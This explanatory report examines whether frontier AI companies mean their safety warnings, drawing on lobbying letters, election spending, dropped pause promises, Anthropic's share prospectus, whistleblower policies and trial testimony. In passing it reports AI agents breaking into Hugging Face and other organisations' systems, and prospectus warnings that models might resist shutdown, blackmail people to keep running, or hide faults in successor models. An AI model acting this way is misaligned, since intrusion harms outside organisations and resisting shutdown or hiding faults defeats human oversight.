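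OpenAI objected to the earlier bill in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's author. It did not play down chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it treated as matters of national security. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage these risks and that the bill would drive companies and engineers out of California. The Future of Life Institute, citing a press report, says OpenAI also objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting, but neither objection appears in the letter.

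A company could believe all of this and still fear a catastrophe. But the letter also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As OpenAI described them, the bills would have backed a federal safety institute, widened access to research resources and promoted education about AI, but none would have required developers to make their models safer.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is harder to defend. That year Altman urged American senators to require licences and outside audits, while OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. The company argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for particular uses. European officials heard a much less urgent message than the senators did, although OpenAI could reply that Altman had more powerful future models in mind.

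Since 2024, most of the recorded opposition from Google has come through associations. One, TechNet, argued that SB 53's reporting rules could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. An association speaks for many members, so its position is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter. Lobbying through an association also lets a company benefit from opposition its executives never have to defend in public. The institute's evidence doesn't show Google or Meta disowning any of these positions.

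Musk's support for SB 1047 is consistent with his warnings, since the bill could have restricted his own company. However, he expressed it in a post on X, his social network, and xAI has taken no recorded position on the later bills.

American state laws may matter less to Mistral and the Chinese companies, so their silence on those laws is not very informative. Mensch has called European regulation far from ideal but "workable". DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard for generative AI, which does not mention frontier risks, and Alibaba helped draft a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content.

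### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

The AI Safety Index says in one place that OpenAI opposed SB 53 and in another that the company took no public stance. A letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025 resolves most of this contradiction. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or say that OpenAI opposed any bill.

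OpenAI states its position on a bill openly when it chooses to. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 has "OPPOSE" in the subject line, and OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), about children's use of companion chatbots, has "SUPPORT". By that standard, OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53.

But OpenAI's proposal would have removed much of the effect of California's SB 53 on the company. OpenAI had already said it would sign the European code and had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate its models. Under the proposal, it could have met California's requirements through those commitments. The blogger nomadsvagabonds argued in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the proposal targeted the core of SB 53.

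OpenAI's proposal would also have reduced what the public learns. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while signatories to the European code send most of their documents to officials. Under the proposal, a developer could probably have met California's requirements without publishing a framework.

OpenAI therefore lobbied to weaken the bill without formally opposing it. The letter took no formal position, as the index's "no public stance" indicates, but its likely effect was roughly what the index's reviewers complained about. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had "lobbied against" the legislation. That is a stronger claim than the letter supports, though OpenAI may have said more in private.

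OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In a LinkedIn post, it called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asked California to also require developers to monitor models for break-ins and other serious incidents during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

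Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for them. He thought the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs when it wanted fewer state rules, writing in its public summary of the letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI, 2025). But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so the new rules would threaten start-ups only if the state extended them to smaller firms.

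OpenAI may simply have learned from its mistake, since it asked for monitoring of the kind of failure it had just suffered. It had also begun paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its largest rivals pay for them too. A promise to keep monitoring regardless of what California decided would have been better evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI had not said whether it would, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The same article quoted Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

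In September OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". What this commits the company to depends on who judges whether a model is safe. In his 2025 letter, Lehane told California that federal agencies were best equipped to do the most advanced testing. A year later, CAISI's former head Conrad Stosz said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the two companies were promising to admit outside evaluators but not asking for more oversight by CAISI. He complained that they wanted to set the terms of the audits and choose the auditors. Stosz now works for an organisation that does such evaluations, so he knows the field well but has a stake in how it develops.

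### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks opposed each other over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded it with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the Future of Life Institute, the rules it opposes include safety testing before release and legal liability for developers.

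The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the network's Public First Action group, which planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

Lehane says that OpenAI does not directly fund any super PAC. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the biggest donors to Leading the Future include Brockman and his wife Anna, as well as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, just as Musk's personal warnings are not xAI's. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and his network sought to override state laws while OpenAI was endorsing one in Illinois. Lawmakers could reasonably wonder which position OpenAI would defend if it had to choose.

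AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cited. The two networks spent about $23 million on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for regulation.

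In the general election on 3 November, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI debate in the closest races also lost. But Republicans did badly across the country, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* cited the cost of living and the war in Iran as reasons for voters' anger. The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws.

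Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by mid-2026 and had just over $20 million left after the election, so it seems to have spent about $100 million. That is more than the tracker counted for all AI super PACs combined. The difference may have paid for state races, general advertising and running costs, or donors may have pledged money they never handed over. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

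Anthropic's $20 million donation matches its public warnings, but it was a small financial sacrifice. The company had about $131 billion on hand by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's analysis of its share prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the donation was about 0.015 per cent of that. It may have hurt Anthropic more politically, because the money went to promoting rules that the Trump administration did not want.

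Musk gave over $445 million during the election cycle, far more than either network spent. There is no sign that he was trying to influence AI policy, so the money is poor evidence of how xAI regards the risks.

### Promises to pause

In earlier versions of their safety frameworks, four of the companies had promised to pause development alone if their models approached certain danger limits. The Future of Life Institute's panel described how each had retreated:

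- Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it can adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.
- Meta also weakened its commitments to pause.

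The companies mainly cite competition as their reason. One reviewer said all the developers now held that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Amodei has explained Anthropic's thinking most fully, arguing that a halt could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The index gives no separate reasons for Google DeepMind or Meta.

Competition is a sensible reason for a company to hesitate to pause alone. If Pellworth, the hypothetical developer, did so, its four equal rivals would carry on, and some of them might be less careful. But if all five promise to pause as soon as one of the others does, none has to go first, so they can all keep the promise without ever pausing.

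A company that openly revises such a promise is usually being candid but also retreating from it. The company may already have benefited from the old promise, for example by recruiting staff who believed it or persuading lawmakers that a compulsory rule was unnecessary, and it keeps any such benefits after the revision.

The timing of a change to a promise matters as well. Suppose Pellworth finds in January that its next model will probably cross the limit, and drops its promise in February, saying only that rivals have made no such promise. This would be true, but it would hide that the promise was about to become hard to keep. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days. That is useful, although a company could probably comply with a justification as incomplete as Pellworth's.

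Even after the promise was dropped, a company could still pause voluntarily. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in the summer and later paused training of its most advanced models, while Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Rivals could have used that time to advance. However, the companies chose when to pause and decide for themselves when it is safe to resume, and a binding promise would have removed that discretion.

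Anthropic did keep another commitment, and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An insincere company would have had to give up a lot of money to do the same, though the refusal also brought Anthropic good publicity.

The limits Anthropic defended were narrower than some admirers may have assumed. When an interviewer asked about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision. The answer was unflattering, but more candid than a denial he could not support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually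 abandoned those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public. The public version, called an S-1, appeared on 26 October. Risk factors, the dangers a company must describe to investors, fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

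Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the 2012 filing for the stock market debut of Meta, then called Facebook. That comparison means little for AI, because Facebook filed years before it released the models at issue here. The list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words, though few people think its products could cause human extinction. Risks took up 28 per cent of Anthropic's filing, compared with about 15 per cent (38 of more than 250 pages) for SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also competes with Anthropic in AI.

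Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models might resist being shut down, use blackmail to keep themselves running, or pass on hard-to-detect faults as they help build their successors. Anthropic said AI might also advance too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard its new models (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that Anthropic's list of risks places these dangers beside more ordinary threats to the business, including damage to Amodei's reputation.

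Anthropic told investors about the dangers it had described in public, but in milder terms. Amodei had once put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 per cent, and reports on the filing mention no comparable figure. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. Passive wording lets a company write that AI might be misused or lose its safeguards without saying who would have let that happen.

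He also noticed a more serious tension between Anthropic's business plan and Amodei's proposals. By his reading, the plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, and in his second essay, on 30 November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants every company to slow down but will not slow down much alone. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the filing, which commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but makes other forms of slowing down depend on the whole industry. Investors could still fairly ask how much of its expected growth the company could achieve under the law its chief executive wants.

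OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June. The public can't compare its warnings with Anthropic's until OpenAI publishes a full prospectus. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, already publish risk factors every year. By early 2019, both had told shareholders that problems with AI could damage their brands, a much smaller danger than those Hassabis and Altman have described.

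### Why a prospectus lists every danger

American securities law requires a company to tell investors about the important risks to their money. If the company leaves out a risk that later causes its share price to fall, shareholders can sue. A clear warning also helps the company defend itself in court when an optimistic forecast turns out to be wrong. Companies planning to sell shares therefore tend to list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News.

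Suppose that a paragraph about rogue AI would reduce what Pellworth raises from its share sale by $1 million. If Pellworth leaves the paragraph out and the danger materialises, it will face $2 billion in claims. It should include the paragraph if it thinks the chance of this is above one in 2,000, because one two-thousandth of $2 billion is $1 million. Pellworth would therefore include the same paragraph whether it put the danger at one in ten or one in a thousand, and investors could not tell which estimate it held.

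Anthropic had good legal reasons to mention extinction in its prospectus, even though no shareholders would survive to sue over it. Amodei, its chief executive, had warned of extreme risks for years. After a lesser disaster, shareholders could easily have challenged a prospectus that omitted a danger he considered serious. The warning in the filing is therefore partly a result of his public statements, which makes it weaker independent evidence that he meant them.

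Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question in September of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers would word such a risk. Investors learn more when a company adds details its lawyers could have left vague, or changes its wording from one year to the next. They should also check whether a risk described as possible has already happened. American courts have allowed shareholders to pursue claims of this kind against Alphabet and Facebook, in both cases over users' data.

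Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warned that models could gain access to other organisations' systems when its own models had already done so. The company had publicly disclosed three such break-ins in July, so it had not hidden them from investors. But a reader of the prospectus would need to know about them to judge how likely another was.

### When a misleading safety claim breaks the law

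SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law excuses statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. In principle, it applies to companies that exaggerate a danger as well as those that hide one.

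The ban may not cover an executive who says that AI in general will never hurt anyone, because he is not clearly talking about his own company's models. Even if he is, the state may have to show that he had no reasonable basis for the statement, and the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The law penalizes companies for breaking a framework, which also made it riskier to retain an unconditional written promise to pause. This may or may not have influenced Anthropic's decision to drop its promise.

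Consumer-protection law covers a wider range of claims. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads customers about something that affects their decision to buy or use a product. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation does not show that any of them broke the law. Consumer law also works better against a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children than against a reassuring opinion about the next 20 years, which nobody can yet prove wrong.

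Shareholders can threaten a company with much larger losses. CBS News reported that investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. If a misleading statement cut the value of a company that size by 1 per cent, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, 10,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. They might not recover all of it, but the threat of a lawsuit gives a listed company a strong reason not to understate a danger when speaking to investors. It has much less to fear from overstating one, because a warning that never comes true seldom costs shareholders money.

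## What employees, whistleblowers and court records add

Speeches, system cards and share prospectuses show what a company chose to tell the public. Outsiders need internal evidence to find out whether its leaders believed something else. The best evidence would be a memo in which executives put a risk at one in ten the same week they publicly called it negligible. Little of the evidence from AI companies is that strong, and most of it is what current and former employees say they saw or heard.

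Evidence from inside companies also has weaknesses. Employees who speak up are not typical, because the most worried are the most likely to resign or write open letters. Some critics have quarrelled with their managers or work for a competitor. A leaked document may be missing pages needed to understand it. In a trial, lawyers call witnesses who help their own side, though those witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination.

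### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

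The "right to warn" letter followed in June. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone but the companies. Engadget reported that they asked for protection from retaliation for raising safety concerns, an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and an end to agreements that stop people from speaking out. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

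Employees are freer to speak now. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it uses them only when both sides promise not to disparage each other. OpenAI still has confidentiality clauses that can limit what people tell the public, but these exempt reports to regulators and reports made inside the company.

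California and Illinois have also passed laws that forbid retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Companies must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. However, California's law covers only people whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents, so someone who trains models might not qualify. The protection also does little for an employee who goes to a newspaper, because it is for reports to officials.

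Meta still enforces the non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of global public policy, signed when she left. She wrote a memoir, *Careless People*, and Meta claimed that she had broken the agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. In 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

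Her case is not about AI catastrophe, and Meta was enforcing a contract she had signed. But an employee thinking of criticising Meta's AI work would presumably notice the consequences she faced.

### Research that companies did not want to publish

Some employees say companies have held back unwelcome research. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said the company had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that she had resigned. The Future of Life Institute says Google has repeatedly clashed with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, and has described dismissals as security or academic disputes.

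Gebru's paper appeared in 2021, so anyone can judge it. It drew mainly on published work about problems such as bias and energy use. Google therefore seems to have been trying not to be associated with the paper's argument, which is less serious than hiding a test result.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that Tom Cunningham, an economist there, had left after complaining that his team was turning into an advocate for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous.

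Both disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. A company can reject a paper because it is weak, and the paper's author is not the best judge of that. A stronger case would involve a finished safety test, a written decision to withhold the results, and a public statement that the results contradicted.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, claimed, without naming anyone, that executives tone down their fears for the press. He came closer than most insiders to accusing companies of believing one thing and saying another. He had worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, so he knew the people who make frontier systems.

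He had also spent only four months at Anthropic, after a longer period at OpenAI, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Much of what he heard in private may therefore have come from OpenAI's staff. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what growing pressure to win would make companies do. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

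Coxon is probably sincere. Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four. He gave up money by resigning and had no stake in making Anthropic's products sound powerful. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence that he was right about what his colleagues think.

Neither company had responded to him when the Associated Press first reported the story, which ETV Bharat carried as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Amodei later said he mostly agreed too.

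One of the two was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote the next day, in the post that put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

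Hubinger's admission is more valuable than Coxon's warning, because he runs the work he was describing and the admission could hurt his employer. It also helps readers interpret Amodei's claim, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Both statements can be true if the right choices include finding a plan that nobody has yet. But someone who read only Amodei's essay would probably think the problem was closer to a solution than Hubinger does.

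### What witnesses said in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's original mission as a nonprofit. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Altman's honesty became a central issue because OpenAI's board had dismissed him in November 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", though he returned within days.

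Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to safety. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviewed releases. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

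Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she may benefit if OpenAI looks bad. But lying under oath would have been a crime, and her support for Altman's return in 2023 makes a simple grudge less likely.

Her testimony was about candour between colleagues, but that also affects what the public hears. If Altman misinformed his technology chief about a safety review, her staff could have unknowingly passed the wrong information on to customers or journalists.

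Other witnesses described a similar problem between Altman and the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* covers the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a board member in 2023, who was concerned that Altman was not open enough for the board to do its job. According to the article, he had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. She suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, as did a former board member and an expert on nonprofits.

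Altman rejected the attacks on his character. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

Musk, the plaintiff, had his own interests in the case. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he described himself as a guardian of AI safety, while OpenAI replied that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI also argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's company xAI.

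News reports are an imperfect substitute for the transcript. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati accuses Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government reports the same words as being about Musk. The Khaleej Times version fits the rest of her testimony better.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The dismissal did not settle whether Altman had told Murati the truth about the safety review.

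### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". At launch it had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

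The letter asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

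Nolan does not say how many people signed from each company, but she names senior signatories from all four. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought people should take it seriously as a warning when such bitter rivals agree.

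OpenAI responded with a company statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow development, so its employees were endorsing the company's position.

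The number of people who sign a letter depends on both what they believe and how free they feel to speak, and the total doesn't show how much each matters. In 2024, when the letter criticised their employers, nearly half of the signatories hid their names. In 2026 more than a thousand people signed a letter that asked nothing of their employers and that some of their bosses had also signed. An Anthropic researcher took little risk by signing a letter that Amodei had signed, and some people may even have felt awkward about not signing.

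A signature is more informative when the company's leaders have not signed. Nolan's list of prominent signatories does not include Mark Zuckerberg, so Meta's employees may have needed more courage to sign than Anthropic's, although Meta's chief scientist made it somewhat safer for them. Even then, a signature shows only a modest belief, because someone could want the tools to exist while thinking the world will probably never need them.

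### Which companies protect people who speak up

The Future of Life Institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, most of them taken from international standards, and gave an average score out of ten. The ratings cover the written rules, and the institute separately assessed how companies had treated people who raised concerns.

| Company | Does it publish a whistleblowing policy? | Score | Record |
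|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework; a broader policy is internal | 5.7 | No known retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct describes how to report concerns | 5.6 | An engineer says Google dismissed him for protesting against military work; Google disputes this |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Resignations over safety; disputes over exit agreements in 2024 |
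| Meta | No, only a harassment policy and a summary | 4.7 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | Anonymous staff leaked details of a project that recorded employees' faces |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, but its parent's code of ethics mentions procedures | 0.5 | Alibaba dismissed a woman in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
| Mistral | No, though it says it has one | 0.5 | No cases found |
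| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | No cases found |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | No cases found |

The clearest conflict between policy and record is at Meta. The institute called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing the agreement against Wynn-Williams and suppressing other dissent. Google scored full marks for protecting people who go to the media as a last resort, but it has a long history of disputes with employees who objected to its work. However, a British employment judge dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had punished her for whistleblowing.

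Anthropic's policy scored zero for protecting disclosures to the media, but the head of its alignment research publicly agreed with a departing critic.

The part of a policy most relevant to candour is its protection for employees who report that their company is misleading the public or suppressing safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored ten out of ten for this protection, and OpenAI scored two. When the institute asked which concerns OpenAI's policy explicitly covers, the company selected lawbreaking, breaches of its safety framework, other safety concerns and pressure to compromise on safety. It did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities or gaps between public claims and internal practice. An employee might still be able to report such a gap under another heading, but OpenAI should make that explicit in its policy.

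All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for instance by tracking the number of reports and cases of retaliation. Some large companies in other industries, including Volkswagen and Siemens, publish yearly whistleblowing figures. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company with few public complaints has few problems or a reporting channel that nobody trusts.

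### More danger or more freedom?

The number of public critics from a company doesn't reliably show how dangerous the company is, because it depends on how willing employees are to speak as well as how many are worried. Suppose that 100 people at Pellworth, the invented developer, are seriously worried and one in ten of them will say so publicly. At a rival, 400 are worried but only one in 100 will speak. The public hears from ten critics at Pellworth and four at the rival.

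The conditions under which people spoke help correct for this. OpenAI's early critics came forward while its exit agreements still threatened their shares, so unusual freedom to speak is a poor explanation for their criticism. Their number probably reflects real alarm inside the company, although journalists also seek out OpenAI's former staff because the company is famous. Anthropic's critics include people who still work there, which suggests that the company tolerates dissent. Their willingness to speak doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, but what they say about the state of alignment research still deserves attention, and much of it probably applies to those competitors too.

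The lack of public critics at DeepSeek and Z.ai is much harder to interpret. The institute found no framework in China for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety, and neither company publishes its own whistleblowing policy, so an engineer at either one who shared Coxon's fears would have good reason to keep them private.

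## Whether warning pays: surveys, experiments and market reactions

Coxon complained that AI executives hide how worried they are. Many critics outside the companies make nearly the opposite complaint, that executives talk about danger because it benefits their companies. Nobody can observe an executive's motives directly, but the critics' complaint also implies that customers, investors or lawmakers reward a company for frightening them. Surveys, experiments and sales figures can test that, at least roughly.

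### What the critics allege

David Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. Replying to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026 and said that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Yann LeCun has made a similar argument.

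Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, suspects a different motive. He told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing", meant to deal with a public backlash before they sold shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks they want to look like the safest bet for investors and so deprive smaller competitors of funding. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," he told the Associated Press in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times.

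Other critics object to the subject of the warnings. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says the real dangers are today's job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present harms, such as military systems that already help to kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and says he advised Coxon before Coxon resigned, does fear extinction, but he thinks the companies' talk uses up the public's desire for action without leading to any.

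| Critic | What the warnings achieve, according to the critic | Who would have to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and LeCun | Rules that hold back competitors | Lawmakers |
| Marcus | A calmer public before the share sales | The public and investors |
| Rolfes | More money for the largest companies | Investors |
| Whittaker and Shoker | Less attention to present harms | The public and officials |
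| Kokotajlo | Less pressure for real restrictions | Lawmakers |

Whittaker complains about priorities but does not accuse anyone of lying. Shoker comes closer to an accusation, since she thinks the change of subject suits Silicon Valley. Only the critics in the first three rows say plainly that companies gain money or power by warning of risks.

Some of the companies' critics think warnings hurt business. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Baker said this was making life difficult for the whole industry and stirring up opposition to data centres. Sacks and Baker could both be right if Anthropic gained customers or favourable rules while every AI company shared the damage, as in the example of Pellworth's speech. But if Baker is right, warnings are probably a costly way for most companies to advertise.

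### The companies' replies

Anthropic's early replies to Sacks were fairly weak, because a company that exaggerated its warnings could have said the same things. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, Amodei listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the things his company stood for and praised the vice president's views on AI in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported support from Hoffman, a prominent technology investor.

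Amodei gave a better answer in August 2026, because outsiders could check it. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training spend, or apply only to the most advanced models. California's SB 53 fits that description, though it could still burden large rivals that are less prepared than Anthropic.

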